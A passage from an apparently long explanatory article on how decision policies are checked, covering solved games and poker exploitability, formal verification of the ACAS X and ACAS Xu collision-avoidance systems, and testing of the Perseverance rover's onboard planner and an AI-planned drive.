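Complete tables are now practical for some familiar games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) stores the result of every Connect Four position in 89.6 gigabytes, by processing whole sets of positions at once. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) does the same for a small board of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where the player faces chance instead of an opponent. The kind of evidence possible still depends on the game's size. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checks game-playing constructions at every position of its smaller games, but has only statistical evidence for two games on standard boards.

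### Hidden cards and exploitability

In Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five public ones, which appear over four rounds of betting. The "heads-up limit" form has two players, fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that they had essentially solved this form, and Bowling and colleagues (2017) published an extended account. The game can reach 3.16 × 10^17 states, fewer than checkers. Because players cannot see each other's private cards, many states look the same to them, which leaves 3.19 × 10^14 decision points.

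A strategy gives the probability of folding, calling or raising at each of these points. It has to be partly random, because a player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting. No strategy can win every hand, so the specification has to concern averages. Exploitability is how much more, on average, an opponent who knows the strategy and makes no mistakes could win against it than they would if both sides played perfectly. An opponent's strategy that wins the most is called a best response.

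In a much smaller game, the program holds a king or a jack with equal probability, and its opponent always holds a queen. Each has put one chip into the pot. The program can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet another chip. After a bet, the opponent can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins. The program always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability *p*.

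The opponent can't tell whether a bet comes from a king or a jack, so to find the best response we weight each hand by how often it leads to a bet, which is 1/2 for the king and *p*/2 for the jack. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so it is worth −2 × 1/2 + 2 × *p*/2 = *p* − 1. Folding loses one chip either way, so it is worth −(1 + *p*)/2. The two values are equal when *p* is 1/3.

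| Program bluffs with the jack | Best response to a bet | Program's average winnings | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | fold | 0 | 1/3 chip |
| one time in three | fold or call | 1/3 chip | 0 |
| always | call | 0 | 1/3 chip |

Results against a particular opponent can mislead. Against someone who always calls, the program that never bluffs wins half a chip per hand, more than the unexploitable program wins.

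Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, describe the same calculation for a full game. The calculation starts at the possible endings and weights each payoff by the probability that the cards and the fixed strategy lead there. It then works backwards, adding up the values wherever the cards or the fixed strategy determine what happens next. Where the responding player must choose, it keeps the action with the highest total over all the situations that player cannot tell apart. One pass gives the exact answer, but Johanson and colleagues estimated that a pass through limit hold'em would take ten years at three billion states per second.

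Organising the calculation around what an onlooker would see, the bets and the public cards, made it practical to find the best response to a fixed poker strategy. The fixed strategy cannot depend on the responder's hidden hand, so the program works out its probabilities once and uses them for up to 1,326 possible hands. It also sorts the hands by strength to add up the payoffs faster, treats equivalent suits alike, and divides the work among many processors. None of these shortcuts makes the answer less exact.

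### What "essentially solved" means

Cepheus, the program that plays the solved strategy, learned by playing against itself. At every decision point it kept a running score of how much better each action would have done, and shifted its play towards the actions with good scores. According to *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015), the training took 4,800 processors 68 days, and compression reduced the storage from 262 tebibytes to 10.9. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand.

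Bowling and colleagues chose their threshold, one thousandth of a big blind per hand, by imagining a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, and always makes the best response. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so at the threshold this perfect opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. The strategy is not exact, though, and an opponent gaining 0.986 thousandths per hand would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over the lifetime, with a standard deviation of about 39,000. A program that played billions of hands could detect the flaw. The guarantee is also weaker in kind than the one for checkers, since it limits only the average loss, and any single hand can still go badly.

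The final check made it unnecessary to trust much of the work that produced the strategy. Cepheus rounded its stored numbers to save space. The proof for its learning method applied to the average of all the strategies it had tried, but the researchers used the last one. They had also computed the average, but discarded it after measuring it as more exploitable. Neither choice undermines the figure of 0.986, because the best-response calculation measured the strategy they kept. A sceptic still has to trust the measuring program, its description of the rules and the hardware. Bowling and colleagues tested that program on small games and against separate calculations for simple hold'em strategies.

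The same measurement revealed weaknesses in earlier programs that matches had largely hidden. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, although a perfect opponent could have won almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris.

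### When nobody can compute the best response

In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, and the two-player competition version has more than 10^160 decision points. The leading programs of the mid-2010s solved a smaller game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then translated real situations into it. Researchers could not compute an exact best response in the full game, so they judged the programs by tournaments.

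Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent that looks only one action ahead. It can query the poker program being tested for how likely it would be to make its latest bet with each possible hand, and it uses the answers to update the probability of each hand. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, assuming that both players only check or call from then on. Since this is a legal way to play, a perfect opponent must win at least as much on average as this one does, so the method gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

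Lisý and Bowling tested four competition poker programs, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Each could be beaten for more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand would lose only 750, and fewer than 24 had separated the top three programs in their matches. Most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same. The results show that a good tournament record establishes little about a program's worst case. They don't show that the programs were weak players, because the test opponent had access to the exact probabilities of their actions and tournament rivals did not.

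A lower bound cannot show that a strategy is safe. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four betting actions. Their test opponent lost 536 thousandths per hand when it used the same four actions, although an exact calculation within that restricted game showed that a perfect opponent would win 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the test opponent won 2,403. The first test alone would have revealed no weakness in a very exploitable strategy.

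Later work also computes exploitability exactly in smaller games and estimates it in larger ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) provides software that computes it exactly for five benchmark games on ordinary hardware. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle play. For larger games, researchers often train an opponent to beat the program, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does for Liar's Poker and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) does for Go, but this again gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

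Some of the strongest recent evidence still comes from matches. Stratego is a board game with more than 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that their program Ataraxos beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and spread the games over three weeks to give him time to look for weaknesses. These conditions test the program harder than an ordinary match would, but 20 games against one person cannot put a limit on how much a perfect opponent would win.

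### The rules supplied the list

Every result here that covers all the branches depends on a list of possible events that the game's rules provide. The rules of checkers determine which moves White can make, and a deck has 52 cards. A programmer can still copy the rules wrongly, and a small difference may matter. In Go on a 4×7 board, for example, the ban on recreating earlier positions changes the result of perfect play, so a proof for one version of the rules does not carry over to another.

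The figure of 0.986 for Cepheus likewise applies to any opponent who plays by the rules of hold'em, however clever, but not to one who has marked the cards. The best-response calculation includes only the events in its description of the game, so cheating would not change the figure.

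## ACAS X: verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance policy

A reviewer of a collision-avoidance policy has to assume something about what the other aircraft will do, because no rules list all its possible moves as the rules of checkers do for an opponent. The aircraft may climb, turn, level off or fly straight on. The assumption matters a great deal for ACAS X, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System. The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to develop it as a successor to TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft have to carry.

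When another aircraft, the intruder, comes dangerously close, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical instruction called an advisory. The 16 advisories range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more". Another message, "clear of conflict", means the pilot need not do anything. The system can change its advice every second. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

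### A policy in the form of a score table

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table its designers computed in advance. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer describe the method in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and a reward or cost for what happens. The probabilities depend only on the present situation and the action. Dynamic programming then works backwards through the model, much as the checkers databases were built back from the endgame, but it weights outcomes by their probability. This gives each advisory a score in each situation, and the system picks the advisory with the highest score.

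The model assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalties are 10,000 and 1. If staying silent carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a near collision and a "climb" advisory cuts it to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 for silence and 2 for "climb", so the system issues the advisory. If the risk under silence is only 1 in 20,000, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5, which is lower than for any advisory. The table is therefore designed to allow small risks, and a reviewer who checks whether it ever permits an avoidable near collision is applying a stricter specification than the designers did.

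The table is too large for anyone to read. It divides a five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions, within which the system interpolates between stored scores, and Cleaveland and colleagues put the number of cases at half a trillion or more. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact count for run 13, the version it examines. Each of 698,819 horizontal arrangements of the two aircraft is combined with 928,125 combinations of altitude difference, climb rates and earlier advice, for a total of 648,591,384,375 points. At one point per second, a person would need more than 20,000 years to read them all. Each point is also only the start of an encounter, which can continue along infinitely many flight paths.

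### Covering many branches with one proof

Jeannin and colleagues first worked out a safe region for each advisory, without using the table. This region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", their model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then climbs at least that fast. The lowest path that complies is a parabola followed by a straight line. An intruder that would pass more than 100 feet below this path is safe from every compliant pilot, so checking one path covers infinitely many branches.

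An aircraft that starts in level flight and accelerates upward at *a* to a target climb rate *v* gains at²/2 of height in *t* seconds until it reaches the target rate, and vt − v²/(2a) afterwards. Here *v* is 25 feet per second and *a* is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.55 seconds. Suppose a level intruder approaches head-on at the same altitude and the gap closes at 800 feet per second. The advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,940 feet apart (800 × 5.55 + 500).

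Pilots take time to react. In the model, they may take up to five seconds, during which they may accelerate up or down at a third of gravity. In the worst case, the pilot starts to dive just before the climb, and the aircraft then needs almost 30 seconds to gain its 100 feet. This increases the required distance nearly fivefold, to about 24,300 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues then wrote a machine-checked proof using the theorem prover KeYmaera. It models an encounter as a loop in which ACAS X either keeps its advisory or switches to another whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft fly on. They proved that no near collision happens, however often the loop repeats, as long as the intruder starts inside the safe region of the first advisory. The proof leaves accelerations, delays and speeds as symbols, so it also holds for other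 values and for later versions of the table.

Each safe region has two definitions. The first refers to every future moment, which suits the proof but would require a computer to check infinitely many moments. The second describes the region's boundary with a few inequalities about the present positions and speeds. A proof in KeYmaera shows that the two definitions are equivalent, so a program can check safety for the whole encounter by evaluating only these inequalities.

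### Comparing the table with the safe regions

With this shortcut, a program could look up the advisory at all 648 billion points and test whether the intruder was in the matching safe region. Assuming pilots take three seconds to respond, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test but another would have passed. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advisory would pass, for instance because the aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

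A longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), separates the two groups. It applied the test to the roughly 196 billion points at which the system's previous message was "clear of conflict". About 15 billion were counterexamples, and another 10 to 13 billion had no safe advisory, depending on how the pilot behaves. The table's advice passed at the remaining 85 to 87% or so.

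In one alarming counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending just as fast. If both carried on, they would pass with about 1,000 feet between them. Instead, the pilot follows the table's advice not to climb and levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder descends into the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that estimate. The developers also found the same kind of behaviour independently, in their own simulations.

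Many other counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it only if the danger grows, whereas the safe regions require each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The full system resolved many of the counterexamples with later advisories when the researchers turned them into test encounters.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or later advisories can still make it safe. To test an upward advisory, the program works out the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could follow before a second advisory takes effect. It then tries the strongest available climb from the end of the lowest path and the strongest descent from the end of the highest. If either keeps the aircraft clear of the intruder, the advisory passes. A failure suggests that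 the table's advice may lead to a near collision that no later advisory can prevent, although different advice at the start would have prevented it.

The table below gives the number of counterexamples under four assumptions about the pilot. "Free acceleration" is how hard the pilot may climb or dive before starting to comply.

| First and second advisories take effect after | Free acceleration | Not safe | Not safeable |
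|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 seconds | almost none | 15.38 billion | 266 million |
| 5 and 7 seconds | almost none | 14.79 billion | 32 million |
| 0 and 1 seconds | half of gravity | 15.45 billion | 399 million |
| 5 and 7 seconds | half of gravity | 15.33 billion | 899 million |

Allowing for corrections reduces the number of counterexamples by a factor of 17 to about 470. A low count can be misleading, though, because a point where no advisory would help does not count as a counterexample. With almost no free acceleration, slower pilots produce fewer counterexamples partly because more encounters become hopeless.

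In one of the cases that remain, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to escape an intruder descending at 3,000, and after that a climb advisory would come too late. An immediate instruction to stop descending would have worked. Jeannin and colleagues turned such cases into short test encounters for the designers.

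The comparison covers only the stored points, and the policy can behave differently between them. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 6 at one point, while at the next point "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 6. Halfway between them, interpolation gives "climb" and "descend" 5 each and "level off" 6, so the policy chooses "level off" even though it is not the best choice at either point. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near or the other aircraft carries a similar system.

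### What the intruder is allowed to do

All these results assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Most aircraft do so most of the time, but a pilot who notices another aircraft approaching has good reason to maneuver. If the intruder accelerates vertically at a tenth of gravity, after 20 seconds it will be about 640 feet from where a straight path would have taken it, which is more than six times the vertical clearance the proof guarantees.

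Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed the assumption by treating an encounter as a game between two pilots. ACAS X chooses an advisory, its pilot chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do, and the intruder then makes its own choice. The proof has to cover the intruder's worst response, because a confused pilot who tries to help may do as much harm as a hostile one. Cleaveland and colleagues found conditions under which the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. Separate versions of the model let the intruder change its vertical speed or its horizontal direction.

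The limits are essential because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. The earlier straight-line proof covers every way of complying with an advisory, but the game proof shows only that at least one suitable manoeuvre exists, which the pilot still has to find and fly.

Neither kind of proof covers a pilot who disregards the advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A model in which the pilot receives instructions only from the collision-avoidance system has no branch for such a conflict.

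### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table is also very large, so researchers compressed it by a factor of about 1,000 into neural networks small enough to carry on board. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and its outputs are scores for a weak or strong turn to either side and for doing nothing. Unlike the table, the networks can't be checked row by row.

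*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the methods for checking such networks into step-wise and multi-step ones. A step-wise method checks whether any input in a given set produces an output in a set of unacceptable ones. For example, it can establish whether a robot ever drives forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, including when its sensors are slightly wrong. The method needs no model of the robot's surroundings.

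Many tools check a property by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If the calculated range of outputs contains nothing unacceptable, the property holds for every input. However, the calculated range is often wider than the true one. For example, if part of a network computes *x* − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, but a tool that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. If it splits the inputs at ½, it gets −½ to ½ for each half. Repeated splitting can usually narrow the range enough to reach a decision, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

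Verification now works very well for the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for ten properties in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original researchers needed from seconds to days per problem, and some of their runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

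A counterexample is again easy to confirm, but a claim that none exists can be trusted only if the tool is correct. One competing tool was penalized on 46 of the 186 problems, and one of the three tools with perfect results was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had an AI system write the code. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check.

### Correct steps on the way to a collision

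Even a network with all ten properties could cause a collision. One property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated every second between strong left and strong right turns would always satisfy it, while the aircraft wove towards the intruder. Conversely, a single wrong turn need not cause a collision if the next advisory corrects it, but Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can build up over a long run. A multi-step check has to include the aircraft's motion as well as the network, and the number of situations to check grows quickly. Researchers have no standard set of multi-step problems comparable to the 186 step-wise ones.

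Bak and Tran checked the ACAS Xu networks over multiple steps by working backwards from all possible near collisions. They calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept only the situations in which the networks would have ordered the turn that led to the near collision, and repeated the process. If no situations are left, the system is safe. If the steps lead back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, they describe a complete encounter that starts harmlessly and ends in a near collision.

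Bak and Tran kept the number of situations finite by rounding positions, angles and speeds before giving them to the networks, so a proof would apply only to the rounded system. When the proof failed, they made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed. In these encounters, the intruder flew straight, the sensors were perfect and the aircraft carried out every turn immediately. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the failures more serious because a usable system must at least handle easy cases. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

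Safe regions make it possible to guarantee safety over many steps by checking each step separately. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked whether a network chooses only advisories that the earlier proof allows whenever the intruder is inside the proven region. If it does, the proof also covers the network, for encounters of any length. They tested networks that give vertical advisories against an intruder in level flight, and left out "clear of conflict".

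The networks passed when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". They failed after each of the six stronger advisories, and the program mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failure for each. In one example, the network's advisory changes from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same rate, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The test uses the original safe regions, so later advisories might resolve some of the other failures, as they did for the table. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a less complete search also found failures after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

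They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. The network did very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its operating range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. Test flights in typical winds would have given little sign of this.

Mapping the regions where the network fails is more useful than finding a single counterexample, because engineers can retrain the network on those regions or hand control to another system there. However, the mapping can take a long time. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of one vertical collision-avoidance network, while a probabilistic method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

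### Correcting the policy in flight

Engineers can also use a safe region while the aircraft is flying. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three options with the ACAS X developers. The designers could penalise advisories outside the safe regions when they compute the table, lower the scores of such advisories during flight, or add a component, known as a shield, that replaces an unsafe advisory before the pilot receives it. A shield makes the correctness of the table or network much less important, since a reviewer can concentrate on the shield and the proof behind it. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields for learned policies mainly on small problems with a limited number of distinct situations.

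A shield built from the original safe regions would also override many of the mild early advisories that ACAS X deliberately gives, so pilots would receive more of the disruptive alerts that the designers wanted to avoid. Safeable regions would reduce this problem. Neither kind of region helps at the 10 billion or more points where no advisory passes the test, because the shield has no better advisory to substitute. An aircraft that starts the encounter inside a safe region never reaches such a point if the intruder flies straight, but it may if the intruder turns.

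## Mars rovers: planning for a few branches and replanning for the rest

A Mars rover can usually stop and wait for its team on Earth to send a new plan, unlike an aircraft on a collision course, which cannot stop and has only seconds to act. But each plan has to last for one or more Martian days, called sols, and the rover must handle whatever happens during that time without help.

*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) lists time, energy use, data storage and position among the things a rover planner can't predict. To allow for this, earlier rovers followed a fixed timetable with generous margins, which wasted a lot of time. The Curiosity rover's activities finished 28% sooner than predicted on average (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). Idle time can also waste energy. The newer Perseverance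 rover uses more power just by being awake than its generator supplies, so its battery charges only while it sleeps.

A contingent plan could use the spare time and energy, but operators have good reasons to want few branches. Meuleau and Smith explain that scientists and engineers must be able to understand and modify the plan, and that they have limited time to simulate its effects on power, temperature and movement. The plan must also be small enough to send over a low-bandwidth radio link and fit in limited storage.

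### The best plan with at most *k* branch points

Meuleau and Smith therefore looked for the plan with the highest expected reward among those with at most *k* branch points. If *k* is zero, the plan is a fixed list of actions. With no limit on *k*, it is the best full policy.

An example with invented numbers shows what each branch point can add. After a drive, a rover's battery has a 50% chance of being high, 35% of being medium, 12% of being low and 3% of being nearly empty. The rover has time for one more activity. Drilling is worth 100 points and needs a high battery. A spectrometer reading is worth 60 and needs at least a medium battery, and a photograph is worth 30 and needs at least a low one. A weather reading is worth 10 and works at any battery level. The rover earns nothing if it runs out of energy during the activity.

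| Branch points | Best plan | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always use the spectrometer | 0.85 × 60 = 51 | – |
| 1 | drill if the battery is high, otherwise use the spectrometer | 50 + 0.35 × 60 = 71 | 20 |
| 2 | as above, but take a photograph if the battery is below medium | 71 + 0.12 × 30 = 74.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | as above, but read the weather if the battery is nearly empty | 74.6 + 0.03 × 10 = 74.9 | 0.3 |

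The first branch point provides most of the benefit because it separates two common cases that call for different actions. The third adds so little that it is hardly worth reviewing.

A test problem in the paper behaves similarly. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Finding the reward earns 6 points and finding the tiger loses 10. Listening takes away 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The tiger's position is random at the start and again after each door opens. With three actions and no branches, the agent's best plan is to listen three times, for −3 points. With one branch point, it can listen, open the door that seems safer, and listen again, for an average of −1 + (0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10) − 1 = 1.6 points. With two branch points, it can listen twice and open a door only if both reports agree, which raises the average to about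 1.86, and a third branch point doesn't raise it further.

To find such plans, Meuleau and Smith treat "observe and branch" as a special action that the agent may use at most *k* times. The calculation uses belief states, which here assign a probability to each situation. It first finds the best unbranched plan for every belief state. After branching, a one-branch plan continues with these unbranched plans, a two-branch plan continues with one-branch plans, and so on.

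The size of the planning problem also depends on which branching conditions are allowed. If a battery gauge has ten possible readings, there are 1,022 ways to choose which readings send the rover down the first of two branches, but only nine ways to split them at a threshold. Even so, Meuleau and Smith say that real rover problems are often too large for an exact method and need approximate ones. This fits Bonet's finding that a limit on branching can make planning harder.

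### Approving a scheduler

Since October 2023, Perseverance has instead used an onboard planner, a program that revises the schedule during the sol. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how it works. The ground team sends up to 100 activities with constraints on each. The planner takes them in order of priority, gives each one a time that satisfies its constraints, and doesn't move it during that run. This can miss the best schedule, but it suits a processor that Agrawal and colleagues describe as over 1,000 times slower than a 2016 desktop chip.

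The planner runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. Between runs, a second program can start the next activity early or delay it slightly.

Chien (2025) notes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that this rescheduling creates many branch points. By 25 September 2025 the planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles over 656 sols, or about 16 per sol. If each cycle had just two possible outcomes, a sol would have 65,536 possible courses. The ground team approves a list of activities and constraints rather than writing out every course, and relies on earlier tests of the scheduler that will turn the list into actions.

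*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what the team specifies. A set of remote observations may run between 11:30 and 13:30, should take 53 minutes, and needs a warm mast and camera. The drive must start after the observations and must not overlap with a radio pass. Photographs of the new location must come after the drive. Limits on battery charge and peak power apply to the whole plan.

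Small differences in these constraints can change what happens much later. If activity D has to come after activity C, the team can require that C has finished, or only that C has either finished or been dropped from the schedule. In one of Parjan and Gaines's tests, an earlier activity ran so long that C no longer fit. D then failed to run under the first rule but ran normally under the second. Both rules look reasonable in a step-wise check, and they differ only on a branch where something else has gone wrong.

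### What the simulations cover

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, tested the scheduler itself before putting it in control. Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements. The tests included ordinary sols, deliberate failures, and real plans from the rover's first 600 sols adapted for the new software. Testing uncovered 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in the software and handled others with workarounds, such as a new rule for operators.

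The daily plan needs its own check, and JPL researchers explored ways to simulate many versions of a sol. *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness* (Chi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches for good activity priorities by simulating the sol ten times at each step. If an activity fails to run in any of the ten simulations, the program changes the priorities or preferred start times and tries again. The simulations draw each activity's duration from a bell curve centred on 90% of the predicted duration, and by default one activity in ten runs late.

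Ten simulations reveal common problems but few rare ones. Curiosity dropped about one activity every 90 sols, and at that rate ten simulated sols would include no dropped activity about 89% of the time. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their samples seldom include extreme cases and suggest deliberately sampling more of them.

The assumed distribution matters as well as the number of samples. Chi and colleagues treat durations as independent, so if five activities each have a 0.1 chance of running late, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A shared cause of delay would make this far more likely, and drawing more samples from the same distribution would not correct the error.

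Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, write that the original idea was to "simulate the multiverse" and deal with any bad outcomes before approving the plan. In operations, the team simulates only the most likely course of the sol, approves the plan, and reacts to problems if they occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the constraints leave little room for surprises about what the rover will do. For instance, the team will not discover after a planned drive that the rover drilled instead.

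The simulator runs real modules of the flight software and starts from the rover's latest data. It also simulates rescheduling, but Connell and colleagues note that it must use predicted temperatures and battery charge, and that it reschedules at different times from the rover because activity durations differ.

### Explaining why an activity dropped out

A planner on the ground uses the same core algorithm as the one on Mars. When it can't fit an activity into the schedule, a tool called Crosscheck helps the team find out why. In the first of two steps that Agrawal and colleagues describe, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of the higher-priority activities, halving the range of possibilities each time until it finds where the conflict begins. This takes about six runs for 40 activities.

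Crosscheck then compares the times that each constraint allows. If every constraint can be met on its own, it tries them in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a combination with no time in common. Realistic plans have never required combinations of more than three. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, describe an activity that had to run at the same time as another, although both needed the same equipment. If there isn't enough energy, Crosscheck lists the activities that use the most so that the team can move one of them.

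These explanations tell the team what to change. But Crosscheck explains one schedule at a time, so it helps little with a conflict that arises only if the morning's activities run late. Yelamanchili and colleagues mention a separate tool that counts how often each activity fails across many simulated runs.

### A deliberately limited planner

JPL also made the planner more predictable by restricting it. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes a first operational version in which activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. Once operators trusted the system, a second version allowed activities to change order and added optional ones that run only if time and energy permit. Several other features remain switched off because their benefits did not justify the effort of testing and supporting them. Chien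 reports that JPL also rejected a more adaptive way to time rescheduling at the design stage because the gains were not worth the extra software and verification.

The planner has performed well so far. In a later talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that it had carried out more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols by December 2025. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system in its first year and a half, six of them about activities that failed. None led the team to return to fixed timetables. In one case, activating a plan by an unusual radio route exposed a software flaw, and the rover rejected the plan file.

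Other problems came from the world model. Hazelrig and colleagues say the mission still uses three power models that nobody has reconciled. They also describe hidden workarounds in the heating software that make it seem "like the rover doesn't obey the laws of physics from time to time". An operator who cannot see these workarounds will sometimes predict the wrong schedule, even if the scheduling algorithm is simple.

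### Routes drawn by generative AI

In December 2025, JPL used generative AI for another part of rover planning, choosing the route of a drive. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then tested the commands on a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the drive was compatible with the flight software. That number measures how closely they examined the simulated drive, not how many different ways the drive could go.

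People made only minor changes to the route, most notably in a narrow corridor where sand ripples were clearer in images taken from the ground. A simulation based only on the orbital data could not have revealed this problem, because the data lacked that detail.

The waypoints also left some decisions to the rover. Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, finds a way around obstacles between waypoints, so Claude could supply a rough route without planning for every rock.

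In *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), NASA's account of the drives, mission staff look forward to kilometre-scale drives that need less work from operators. On longer drives, the rover would have photographed less of the route from the ground beforehand, so reviewers would have less of the kind of evidence that led to the correction in the corridor.

### When waiting is safe

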